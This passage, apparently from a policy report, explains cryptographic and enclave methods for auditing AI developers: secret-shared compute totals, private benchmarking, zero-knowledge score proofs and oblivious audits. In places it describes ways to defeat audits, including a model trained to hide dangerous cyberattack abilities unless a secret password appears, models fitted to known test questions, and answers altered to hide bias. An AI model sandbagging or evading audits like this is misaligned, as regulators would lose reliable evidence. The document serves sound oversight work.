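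5. The servers publish the total, with a list of the developers and data centres it covers.

The method requires negligible computation. With five developers and three servers, there are only 15 shares. A total of 10²⁷ has 90 binary digits, so 16 bytes per share are ample, and the shares take up 240 bytes altogether. Each server then performs four additions, and checking the commitments adds little work.

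The first step is much harder, as *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) shows. It proposes that every developer log all the work its chips do, regularly publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor verify it. Since developers use different chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, each would have to convert its chip hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and publish the conversion rates. Each would also have to estimate how much of its hardware sat idle, including spare machines and racks not yet switched on.

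Dean and Larsen then separate work that makes models more capable from everything else, but say they have no precise definition of the difference. The two can overlap, as when a developer answers a customer's question and later trains on the answer. They consider their basic method too weak against a developer that wants to cheat, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. In an industry where a few developers have most of the chips, an error of 6% can exceed the combined computing power of all the small developers.

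The rules for an industry total also have to settle how to count a training run that starts in November and ends in February, whether failed runs count, and whether the cloud company or its customer reports rented chips. If several products share one base model, the developer should count that model's training only once. The participants should first practise on invented data to catch misunderstandings before the real figures are hidden.

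### What the total gives away

Suppose five developers hold 60,000, 35,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 1,000 chips, and the servers publish the total of 100,000. The second developer can subtract its own 35,000 and learn that the other four hold 65,000 between them. It then knows that the first developer has at most 65,000 chips, which is only 8% above the real figure of 60,000.

Official statisticians face the same problem when one or two companies dominate an industry. Many use the *p*% rule, under which they withhold a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within *p*%. The most dangerous case is the second-largest contributor estimating the largest. If the total is *T* and the two largest figures are *x*₁ and *x*₂, the second contributor's estimate is *T* − *x*₂, which is too high by

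*R* = *T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂.

*R* is the combined amount held by every contributor except the two largest, and *x*₁ is the amount held by the largest. The statisticians withhold the total if *R* is less than *p*% of *x*₁. In the example, *R* is 5 and 10% of 60 is 6, so a 10% rule would withhold the total. If the five developers held 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5, *R* would be 30 and the limit only 4, so the statisticians could publish the total.

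A statistician normally looks at the figures before applying the rule, but servers can apply it while the figures stay hidden. They find the two largest, do the subtraction and comparison inside the protocol, and publish the total only if it passes. This is quick for five developers. But statistical offices usually keep *p* secret, because knowing it helps people narrow down the withheld figures, and here the server operators would know it. If a 10% rule blocks the total, the refusal also reveals that the largest developer has more than ten times as much computing power as all those below the top two combined.

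The rule also assumes that the second developer knows nothing about the three small developers. If public records show that those three have at least 4 thousand chips in total, the second developer can lower its upper limit for the first from 65 thousand chips to 61 thousand.

Rivals can learn more by pooling their figures. If the second and third developers do this, they know that the first has at most 62. If all four smaller developers do, they can subtract their combined 40 from the total of 100 and learn that the first has exactly 60. As in the chip count, any *n* − 1 of *n* developers can work out the last one's figure, even if every server is honest. Collusion may not even be necessary, because a cloud company that rents chips to several developers, or an investor with a stake in several, may already know most of the figures.

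Two totals can reveal a figure that neither reveals alone. Suppose five developers have a total of 100, and the next total, after a sixth joins, is 112. If the original five haven't changed, the newcomer has 12. If rivals think the five have grown to between 104 and 108, they can infer that the newcomer has between 4 and 8. The same subtraction works on a worldwide total and an American one, or on totals with and without rented chips, so the auditor has to compare each new total with every earlier one before releasing it. It would be safer to publish one total a year for a fixed group, and to make newcomers wait until several can join at once.

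### Why random noise works badly here

Random noise suits a handful of developers no better than it suited SCRAM's small groups of firms. Differential privacy makes it possible to calculate how much noise they would need. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of inputs *A* and *B* that differ only in one developer's figure, and for any set of results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*A*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*B*) ∈ *S*].

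With ε = 1, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely under a developer's real figure as under any other figure the rules permit. For a sum, the standard method adds noise with an average size of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one developer could change the total. The servers must generate the noise jointly so that no operator can subtract it.

If each developer may hold anything from 0 to 60, then Δ is 60, and with ε = 1 the average size of the noise is also 60. The true total is 100, but more than a third of the time the published total would be below 40 or above 160. The same noise would hardly matter in Estonia's VAT system. If 80,000 companies had an average figure of 20, their total would be 1.6 million, and an error of 60 would be about 0.004% of that.

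Raising ε to 10 cuts the average noise to 6, but the factor of 2.7 becomes 22,000, which guarantees very little. Repeated releases also weaken the protection, because their values of ε add up. Four quarterly totals, each with ε = 1, together give only the protection of ε = 4.

A weaker promise might be workable. Noise averaging 6 would keep rivals from reliably telling whether a developer had 60 or 54, though they could still tell 60 from 20. This is closer to the aim of the *p*% rule, and the noisy total would usually be within about 10% of the true total. Developers who want to hide their general size would still have to stay out of the total.

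### Publishing less than the total

The servers can also publish a less precise answer. The table shows what the second developer, which holds 35, could deduce from different answers in the same example.

| Published answer | What the second developer learns |
|---|---|
| The total is 100 | The first has at most 65 |
| The total is between 75 and 125 | The first has at most 90 |
| The total is above 80 | The other four have more than 45 between them |
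| At least one developer has more than 50 | One of the other four does |
| The first developer proves that it has less than 70 | The first has less than 70 |

Publishing a band instead of the exact total gives the public a rough idea of size and protects the first developer much better. But if the total is near the edge of a band, a small change can push it into the next one and reveal more than usual. The bands also have to stay the same from year to year, since two overlapping bands together give a narrower range than either one alone.

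A yes-or-no answer reveals the least, as long as the auditor doesn't keep asking with different thresholds. Seven such questions, each halving the range, are enough to find any whole number from 0 to 127. The operators should therefore agree on one threshold before the developers commit to their figures, and use no other.

For a legal limit, the best choice is usually a separate proof from each developer. This requires no cooperation between rivals and no servers holding shares of the data, which could collude. The developer publishes a commitment to each entry in its log. If the commitments are of a kind that can be combined, anyone can multiply them to get a commitment to the log's total. The developer then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the limit minus this hidden total is not negative. The regulator learns which developer has failed to give a proof, which a total across developers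 would not reveal. The rules must count earlier training towards a model's total, or a developer could train a model halfway, rename it and restart the count from zero.

Anthropic has given an answer of this form without a proof, saying that most of its 2026 models were under 10²⁶ while keeping the exact figures private. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that even this put the company at a competitive disadvantage, since developers normally keep such numbers secret. If Anthropic had committed to its training logs at the time, it could now prove the statement without revealing any more. The proof would still depend on the logs being complete and signed by a source other than Anthropic, such as the chips.

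### What the total is worth

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms. This makes a total harder to interpret, because the same computing power produces better models each year. Nesov guesses that with methods that became available in 2026, developers need only about a third as much computing power to train an equally good model. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer using the new methods could match it with 10²⁶. If the industry total stayed flat during that change, AI development would appear to have paused even though models were improving.

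According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶, even if it did nothing to slow its research. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers use it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. An auditor interested in the speed of progress should therefore ask how much computing power goes into all research and development, not only the largest training runs.

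Dean and Larsen base their plan on the same quantity. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Such a cap applies to each developer's share, so individual proofs would again suit it better than an industry total. Anthropic has started to publish how it allocates its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

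Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, also has problems as a measure of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based mainly on it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites a counterexample from Kaplan's post, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also measure loss on different texts, so an auditor couldn't combine their figures even if both were accurate.

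A total could matter most in a treaty, where each side wants to know how fast the other is building. backslashN considers Anthropic's disclosure very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring chips, because a country that needs less computing power can hide it more easily. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models may be exceptions to the word "most" in its announcement. That is a fair reading, but better algorithms will keep lowering the requirement. Running at 40% of top speed, 25,000 H100s take about four months to train a model that needs 10²⁶ operations. If the same model later needs only 10²⁵, 2,500 chips can train it in the same time, and a count limited to large data centres would miss them.

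## Test scores computed or proved with cryptography alone

As algorithms improve, computing power becomes a weaker guide to what a model can do, so an auditor may prefer to test the model itself. In 2024, Nishanth Chandran and colleagues at Microsoft Research India proposed "private benchmarking", which tests a model without showing the developer the questions or the auditor the weights. Depending on whom the two sides trust, they can give the questions and weights to a third party, use an enclave, or rely on cryptography alone.

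The auditor and developer can use MPC or homomorphic encryption to compute the model's answers while keeping the questions and weights hidden. Alternatively, the developer can run the test normally and give a zero-knowledge proof of the score. This is faster, but the developer usually sees the questions.

### One layer of a language model under MPC

A language model passes text through a stack of almost identical layers. Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that many of these experiments use, has 32. Each token enters a layer as a list of numbers, and in simplified form the layer does this:

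1. It multiplies the list by three tables of weights, which gives the token a "query", a "key" and a "value".
2. It multiplies the query by the key of every token so far, which gives each of them a relevance score.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1.
4. The layer averages the values in those proportions and multiplies the result by another table of weights.
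5. It multiplies by more weights, applies an "activation function" to each number separately, and multiplies by weights once more.

Between these steps the layer also rescales the numbers to keep them in a normal range, which is called normalisation.

Suppose several servers hold shares of the question and the weights. Multiplying by a table of weights takes millions of multiplications, but none depends on another's result, so the servers can send all the masked numbers in one large message and wait only once.

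Softmax is much more awkward. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the proportion for token *i* is

e^*s*ᵢ / (e^*s*₁ + … + e^*s*ₙ).

Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The servers can only add and multiply, so they have to approximate the exponentials. They can, for example, compute (1 + *s*/256)²⁵⁶ by squaring 1 + *s*/256 eight times, which gives 0.3672 for *s* = −1 instead of the true 0.3679. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, and the division then needs another chain of multiplications. Protocols usually also subtract the largest score first to keep the numbers small, and finding the largest requires comparisons.

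Comparisons are hard because a share contains no information about the size of the secret. For example, the simplest activation function replaces negative numbers with zero. In arithmetic modulo 100, the numbers from 50 to 99 can stand for negative numbers, so 95 means −5. If Server 1 holds the share 45, the secret is 12 when Server 2 holds 67, and −5 when Server 2 holds 50. To find the sign, the servers have to add their shares digit by digit while keeping every digit and carry hidden, and they have to do this for thousands of numbers in a layer.

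When a model runs on an ordinary chip, multiplying by its weight matrices takes most of the time. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), a review of 62 systems, reports that under cryptography, softmax, activation functions and normalisation take most of the time instead. Most researchers in the field have worked on faster approximations of these operations.

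Some systems prepare these steps in advance. Suppose a trusted dealer picks a random mask, say 30, and writes a table in which row *y* contains *f*(*y* − 30), where *f* is the activation function. The dealer splits the mask and every table entry into two shares and gives each server one share of each. During the test, the servers publish the hidden number plus the mask. If the number is 12, they publish 42, and their two shares of row 42 add up to *f*(12). The numbers in a real model would need far too many rows, so a technique called function secret sharing compresses the table into a short key.

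Each key works only once, because reusing a mask would reveal the difference between two secrets. The keys for a whole model are therefore enormous. Sigma (2024), which three of the private benchmarking researchers helped design, works this way. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reduced each of these steps to one batch of comparisons and one table lookup. The system ran 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than Sigma, with keys 20% to 24% smaller.

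### The same layer under homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the auditor encrypts the question and the developer computes on it using unencrypted weights. Multiplying by a weight takes fairly little compute because only one of the two numbers is encrypted. A single ciphertext, or encrypted message, can also hold many numbers. In *Cachemir*, a system by Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), it holds 32,768.

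A ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row, 13 in *Cachemir*, before the developer has to refresh it with a very slow operation called bootstrapping. Softmax, activation functions and normalisation reach this limit quickly because the developer has to replace them with polynomials or repeated calculations that contain long chains of multiplications.

A polynomial also matches the original function only within a chosen range. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound under which the polynomial's degree grows in proportion to the width of that range. Language models produce a few numbers far larger than the rest, so the range must be wide. Fan and colleagues use a version of Llama 3 8B whose weights have been adjusted to spread these large values over many positions.

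Yu and colleagues timed each part of one layer of Llama-3-8B while it produced one token. The table groups their results, in seconds.

| Step | Ordinary processor | Nvidia A100 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by weights | 9.9 | 0.69 |
| Multiplying queries, keys and values | 2.5 | 0.13 |
| Softmax, activation function and normalisation | 50.4 | 0.05 |
| Bootstrapping | 360.2 | 1.78 |
| Share of the time spent reading the prompt | 53.1 | 0.38 |
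| Whole layer | 477.8 | 3.02 |

On the ordinary processor, multiplying by weights took only 2% of the time and bootstrapping took 75%. The A100 computed the polynomials very quickly, but bootstrapping still took more than half the time.

An auditor also needs to know whether the approximations change the score. Yu and colleagues checked this on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Llama-3-8B scored 71.32% in its normal form and 71.57% with the approximations, a difference too small to matter in most audits.

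### How long a test would take

PUMA (2023), an MPC system with three servers, was the first to run a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). It took about five minutes per token. At that speed, 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each would take about 2.9 years. The table repeats the calculation for later systems, using figures from Das and colleagues for all except *Cachemir*.

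| System | Method | Parameters | Time per token | Time for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | MPC, three servers on a fast local network | 7 billion | 5 min | 2.9 years |
| Sigma (2024) | MPC, two servers with AI chips, and a dealer | 7 billion | 23 s after preparation | 80 days |
| BumbleBee (2025) | MPC with homomorphic encryption, two parties with ordinary processors | 7 billion | 14 min | 7.9 years |
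| *Cachemir* (2026) | Homomorphic encryption, one A100 chip | 8 billion | 97 s | 11 months |

These figures are only a rough guide, because the systems used different hardware and made different security assumptions. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems in their review had directly comparable published results. PUMA's five minutes is the time for the first token. Each later token took 164 seconds, which would shorten the test to about 19 months. The *Cachemir* figure is an estimate made by adding up the timings of separate parts.

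Sigma looks fastest because its figure excludes preparation. It needs 255 gigabytes of keys per token, or more than 76 million gigabytes for the whole test.

The questions are independent, so the auditor and developer can divide the work among many chips. With 1,000 A100s, *Cachemir* would finish in about eight hours. That is about 8,000 chip-hours, or $16,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which is affordable for an official audit. Answering questions in batches also saves time. NEXUS, another homomorphic system, takes about 28 minutes per token for one question on four A100s, but 52 seconds per token when it handles 32 questions together.

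The models are the larger problem. Das and colleagues found that the largest ordinary model anyone had run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, and that this record had stood since 2024. Nesov's estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, by comparison, was 450 billion active parameters. Das and colleagues extrapolated the published costs to a model with 405 billion parameters:

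| System | Time per token | Main burden besides time |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma | 6.4 min | 4.9 terabytes of keys per token |
| NEXUS, 32 questions together | 44 min | four A100 chips |
| PUMA | 2.6 h | 119 gigabytes of messages per token |
| BumbleBee | 13 h | 43 gigabytes of messages per token |

At 44 minutes per token, one machine with four chips would need 25 years to run the test. That is 880,000 chip-hours, or almost $1.8 million at the same price. A developer could afford this once, but probably not for every new model. The estimate is also based on only 300 tokens per answer, and current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

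Multiple-choice tests are far more practical, because the model only has to produce one token per question. Fan and colleagues ran a 128-token prompt through all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B in 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip. A thousand questions of that length would take about four days. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the same test on a model with 450 billion parameters would take about eight months on one chip, or two and a half days on a hundred.

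That estimate is probably too low for a mixture of experts. The developer can't see which parameters an encrypted token needs, so a simple system has to use them all. Long prompts are another obstacle. *ENSI* (2025) handled prompts of 2,048 tokens, but with a model of only 700 million parameters. Much of the research still uses models the size of BERT, an early language model with 110 million parameters. Even at that size, *MOAI* (2026) took 2.36 minutes per input with a GPU, averaged over a batch of 256.

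In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) compared MPC and homomorphic encryption on the same hardware. They expect future hardware to favour homomorphic encryption, because chips usually improve faster than networks. MPC's cost also depends heavily on how much data the servers exchange, since cloud companies charge for data transfer by volume.

The choice of method also determines who could steal the model. With PUMA, the developer would send shares of its weights to three servers, and any two operators could combine their shares to recover the whole model. With Sigma, the dealer and one server operator could do the same. Few developers would risk their weights this way for a test score. BumbleBee needs no third party, and with homomorphic encryption the weights never leave the developer's machines.

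Homomorphic encryption doesn't stop the developer from running a different model. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume that everyone follows the protocol and only 4 protect against parties that don't. Fan and colleagues don't claim to keep the weights secret from whoever receives the encrypted answers. An audit would therefore need extra protection against a developer who swaps the model and against a recipient who tries to learn the weights.

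### Proving a score after an ordinary test

Zero-knowledge proofs deal with the switched model directly. A proof of a test score works as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. The auditor sends the questions and the correct answers.
3. The developer runs the model at normal speed.
4. The developer proves that a model with the committed weights gets at least a certain number of questions right.
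5. The auditor checks the proof.

Only the developer handles the weights, so outsiders couldn't steal them by colluding. The auditor doesn't have to trust the developer to run the right model or to count the correct answers honestly.

Softmax and activation functions are also easier to handle in a proof than under MPC, because the developer can see every number in the calculation. As *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* explains, the developer can compute e^*s* normally, rather than build it out of additions and multiplications, and then prove that the input and output appear together in a public table. The table has to be finite, so the proof rounds the model's numbers. The proven score therefore belongs to the rounded model, and the auditor should check that this model answers like the original.

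A proof can also cover a whole answer at once. A model writes its answer one token at a time, but once the answer exists, a single pass over the question and answer shows which token the model would choose at each position. This works if the model always picks the most likely token, or if both sides agree in advance on the random numbers it uses.

Proving still takes much longer than running the model. zkLLM, which Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published in 2024, proved one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving 1,000 answers one after another would take about ten days. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 450 billion would take about a year, though the developer could again divide the questions between machines. For long answers, proving is far more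 practical than encrypted inference.

Bucknall and colleagues found that this approach lets the developer see the questions. The auditor then can't safely reuse them, and some may be too dangerous to share at all.

### Fixing the model before drawing the questions

A correct proof can still mislead the auditor. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, 2026) certified a model as over 99% accurate, but it scored under 30% on fresh samples of the same kind. The proof was valid but covered only the audit questions. They examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, mostly because the developer could know the questions before committing to a model or to its training data.

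Their remedy is to change the order. The developer first commits to its model, so it can no longer fit the model to the questions. The auditor then draws questions at random from the kind of material the model will face in use, and the developer proves its score on them. Existing proof systems can stay as they are. For example, Luck and colleagues show that an older scheme for proving the accuracy of decision trees becomes secure when used in this order.

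Because the model is fixed before the draw, ordinary sampling theory applies. If the auditor draws *n* questions independently, a result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured score differs from the true one by more than δ:

Pr[error > δ] ≤ 2e^(−2*n*δ²).

For a margin of 5 percentage points and 99% confidence, the right-hand side has to be at most 0.01. Solving for *n* gives

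*n* ≥ ln(200) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,060.

| Margin of error, at 99% confidence | Fresh questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 265 |
| 5 points | 1,060 |
| 2 points | 6,623 |
| 1 point | 26,492 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. The number needed doesn't depend on the size of the model or on how many questions exist. But each question takes time to write and to prove, so most audits would have to accept a margin of several points.

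The auditor also has to decide how to treat borderline models. Suppose the law allows at most 10% wrong answers. Luck and colleagues' rule adds the margin to this limit, so on a test of 1,060 questions, a model passes if it gets at most 15% (159 questions) wrong. A model has at least a 99% chance of passing if its true error rate is 10% or less, and at least a 99% chance of failing if that rate is above 20%. Models in between may pass or fail. If wrongly passing a bad model would be worse than failing a good one, the auditor can subtract the margin instead and allow only 5% wrong answers.

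This guarantee holds for only one attempt. If a developer with an unacceptable model has a 1% chance of passing and can try ten slightly different versions, its chance of passing at least once could be almost 10%. The rules should limit retries or require a larger margin each time. Every retry also needs new questions, because the developer has seen the old ones.

Drawing the questions late doesn't help if they come from a small public collection, because a developer could train on the whole collection before it commits. The auditor needs newly written questions or a large collection that it has kept secret.

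The developer may worry that the auditor will choose unusually hard questions. The two sides can address this by drawing the questions at random together. The auditor commits to its collection of questions, and each side commits to a random number. They then reveal the two numbers and use the sum to select questions from the collection, so neither side controls the choice.

A test score can still mislead even when both sides follow these rules. On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer wants a low score. It could train the model to fail questions about cyberattacks unless the prompt contains a secret password. The model would also fail fresh questions, so the developer could truthfully prove its low score. To find the hidden ability, the auditor would have to try different prompts or retrain the model, and a proof of a single fixed test includes neither.

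### Hiding which questions count

Without a proof, an auditor has to rely on the answers the developer sends back, and the developer can change them. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, mention a Reuters investigation of Meta's public ad library. Meta found out which words Japanese regulators were searching for, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up, so its service looked cleaner to the regulators than it was.

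A developer may be able to falsify an audit by changing very few answers. Suppose an auditor checks whether a model approves men and women at the same rate, using 200 cases of each. Changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so the developer can hide a one-point gap by changing two of the 400 answers.

Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol called R²espIR to make this harder. The auditor and developer agree on a large set of candidate questions, and the developer answers all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then reads only a random selection, and the developer can't tell which answers the auditor has read.

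The method for doing this is called private information retrieval. Suppose the developer has stored the answers 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it over. The developer multiplies each encrypted number by the matching answer and adds up the results:

(0 × 1) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 1) = 1.

The developer gets this result encrypted and returns it for the auditor to decrypt. The developer used all four answers in the same way, so it doesn't know which one the auditor wanted. The auditor can also check that the developer used the answers it committed to.

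This method is much faster than encrypted inference because the developer runs the model normally and uses homomorphic encryption only to look up the answers. A lookup took 0.12 seconds in a one-gigabyte database and 3.6 seconds in an eight-gigabyte database. A set of 20,000 answers of 300 tokens each would take up only about 24 megabytes, although a long answer might need several lookups.

A developer that wants to cheat now has to change answers throughout the candidate set, which makes it easier to catch. The auditor can include some "canaries", questions whose normal answers it already knows, for example because it asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the developer changes a fraction *f* of all answers and each of *k* canaries has a probability *q* of going unrecognised, the chance of catching it is

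1 − (1 − *qf*)ᵏ.

Godinot and colleagues calculated how much harder R²espIR makes it to hide bias, using small models trained on public data. On records of American criminal defendants, a developer trying to hide half of a racial gap had to change 39 answers if it knew the questions, but 156 under R²espIR. With 50 canaries, the chance of catching the developer rose from 68% to 90%. On a set of social media posts where one group was very small, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

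R²espIR lets the developer read every candidate question, so it can't keep dangerous questions secret or stop the developer from training on any of the questions later. The developer could also answer the whole set with a different model, and canaries would reveal this only if the two models answered them differently. Godinot and colleagues suggest that a stronger version would run a committed model on encrypted questions and prove that the calculation was correct. That would hide the questions and prevent the developer from switching models, but it would add the computation needed for a proof to encrypted inference that is already slow.

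### Checking that customers get the tested model

A developer could pass an audit with one model and then serve another, perhaps because the tested model is more expensive to run. Customers can check for this using the commitment from the audit. As Luck and colleagues describe, the auditor can sign and publish the commitment. The developer then sends each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it. The customer learns nothing about the weights except that the auditor tested them.

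Proving every answer is far too slow for a chatbot, since zkLLM took minutes to prove a single pass. *Show Me You Comply* describes two systems that need less computation. One of them, Immaculate, by Guo and colleagues, requires proofs for only a random sample of answers. The developer links its answers in a chain of hashes, each of which depends on the answer and the previous hash, so it can't rewrite its records after learning which answers are in the sample. Like random checks of a data centre's traffic, this works well against widespread switching but could easily miss switching in a few requests.

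Priveri, by Pal and colleagues, runs the model under MPC and inserts test inputs at random positions to detect whether a different model is being used. It took 22.1 seconds per token with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. That is fast for MPC, but 300 tokens would take almost two hours, so it suits occasional checks better than a public service.

An auditor can also do a simple check without cryptography by asking some of the test questions again through an ordinary customer account and comparing the answers. This costs little, but it works only if the developer can't recognise the auditor. Small differences between chips can change a model's wording, so the auditor would have to allow for some variation.

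The weights are only part of what customers use. Developers add hidden instructions to each conversation, filter some questions and answers, and give models tools such as web search. Any of these can change the model's behavior without changing the weights. The commitment should therefore also include the instructions, the filters and the text-generation settings. Developers change these often, so the rules must specify which changes require a new test. Otherwise a harmless correction would cancel the certificate, or the developer could present an important change as a small one.

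If customers need evidence with every answer, a secure enclave is more realistic. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that running language models in the protected mode of an H100 chip reduced tokens per second by only 4% to 8%.

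## Test scores computed in secure enclaves

An enclave avoids the extra computation of pure cryptography because the chip works on decrypted weights and questions. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* points out that running a model requires direct access to its inputs, weights and outputs. The developer and the auditor therefore have to agree on which program gets that access and make sure no other program does.

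### Checking an enclave before sending it anything

Trask and colleagues describe three mechanisms for this: measurement, reproducible builds and verification. To measure its software, the enclave hashes each layer as it loads, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control. A common way to combine the hashes is to start with a fixed value *M* and update it at every layer:

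*M*(new) = H(*M*(old), H(next layer)).

If anyone changes a single character in any layer, the final *M* comes out different. But *M* alone is just a string of digits, so both sides need to know what it ought to be. They can find out if the software has a reproducible build, which means that anyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same file, down to the last bit. An audit then runs as follows:

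1. The two sides agree on the software. Each side compiles it, or asks somebody it trusts to do so, and calculates the expected measurement.
2. One side starts the enclave, which measures its software and creates a new pair of encryption keys.
3. Each side sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns an attestation containing the measurement, the random number and its public key, all signed by the chip.
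4. Each side checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected one.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the questions, over connections tied to the enclave's public key.
6. The program runs and sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should receive it. The enclave then shuts down and destroys the key to its memory.

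The random number prevents the machine's operator from replaying an old attestation from an honest session. The public key prevents the operator from showing the auditor a genuine attestation from one machine and collecting the questions on another. Reproducible builds make it hard to substitute software secretly, because a single honest person can expose the substitution by compiling the code and publishing the mismatch.

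The agreed software must also prevent tampering and data leaks. If it allowed remote logins, an administrator could wait until both sides had checked the attestation and then change the program. Enclaves therefore run modified operating systems with the keyboard, screen and remote login disabled, and their programs can send messages only to approved destinations.

### Who takes the place of the server operators

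In MPC, the data stays secret unless too many server operators collude. With an enclave, according to Trask and colleagues, the cloud operator and the chip maker would have to collude to expose the data. The chip maker could vouch for a fake chip, but it doesn't have the machine, and the cloud operator, which does, can't read the machine's memory. Attestations would no longer prove anything if the secret numbers inside a chip leaked or the chip maker mishandled the keys it uses to certify chips.

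The chip maker also writes the lowest layers of software, which are closed-source, so nobody else can rebuild them. Users can limit the risk by rejecting versions older than a chosen one. Every customer gets the same software, so a cloud operator can't use it to target a particular auditor.

*Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), by Stanford's Hazy Research group, which built a private chat system, describes this arrangement as "in Jensen and Lisa We Trust", referring to the heads of Nvidia and AMD. The group's demonstration required even more trust, because it ran on a Microsoft cloud service that used closed-source software for its virtual machines.

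One advantage of enclaves over secret sharing is that an enclave's memory key exists only while the enclave is running. Someone who copied the encrypted memory and broke into the chip later would not find the key. With secret sharing, server operators who keep their shares can collude years after an audit.

An audit that uses enclaves requires both sides to trust one of a few chip makers, whereas an MPC audit can use operators with opposing interests. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so in a joint audit by the United States and China, the Chinese side would have to believe that the American government could not compel these companies to help it. Enclaves are easier to accept when both sides already trust the same manufacturer.

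### Remote queries for the Christchurch Call

The software behind the best-known enclave audits began as a tool for studying social media. In 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack. Governments and technology companies then formed the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online. Its members wanted outside researchers to study how platforms recommend content, but the data contained personal information and trade secrets.

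OpenMined adapted PySyft, its open-source Python library, for this purpose. In the project with Dailymotion, a French video platform, no enclave was necessary. Beers and Toner describe the procedure:

1. Dailymotion loaded data onto its own secure server, including each video's title, tags and how strongly its algorithm recommended the video.
2. It gave the researchers invented data in the same format, so that they could write and test their code.
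3. The researchers proposed a question, explained their method and submitted the code.
4. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real data.

The UK government's case study, *OpenMined*, reports that four outside researchers sent queries to Dailymotion and LinkedIn before the project's first phase ended in November 2023. Each platform limited how much the answers could reveal about individual users, and PySyft enforced the limit with differential privacy. The researchers asked whether the algorithm gave an extra boost to sexually suggestive videos, and found no disproportionate boost for highly suggestive ones.

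This arrangement protects the platform's data but not the researchers' question or code. Dailymotion saw both and could have refused either. The researchers also had to trust that the data on the server was real and complete, because no third party had signed it. These conditions are tolerable for a study of recommendations, but an auditor whose questions about biological weapons must stay secret could not use the same setup.

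### A rehearsal with GPT-2

In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried an enclave instead. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used public stand-ins for the secret material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 chip, so neither the model's owner nor the auditor owned the machine.

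Both organisations first loaded fake versions of their files, which a researcher used to write the test. The researcher attached rules on what data the code could use, how it could run and who would get the result. Staff on both sides approved the code and the rules, and a shared log recorded every action. The enclave then received the real files, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

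With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. (Beers and Toner give the total only as "under two hours".) Even with a tiny public model and willing partners, people spent far longer agreeing on the test than the computer spent carrying it out, though a five-row test is weak evidence about speed.

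The trial also let Anthropic read the evaluation code and let the institute see the whole design of the model. This didn't matter because the files were public, but developers treat the design of their leading models as a trade secret.

### Testing Gemini on questions Google couldn't read

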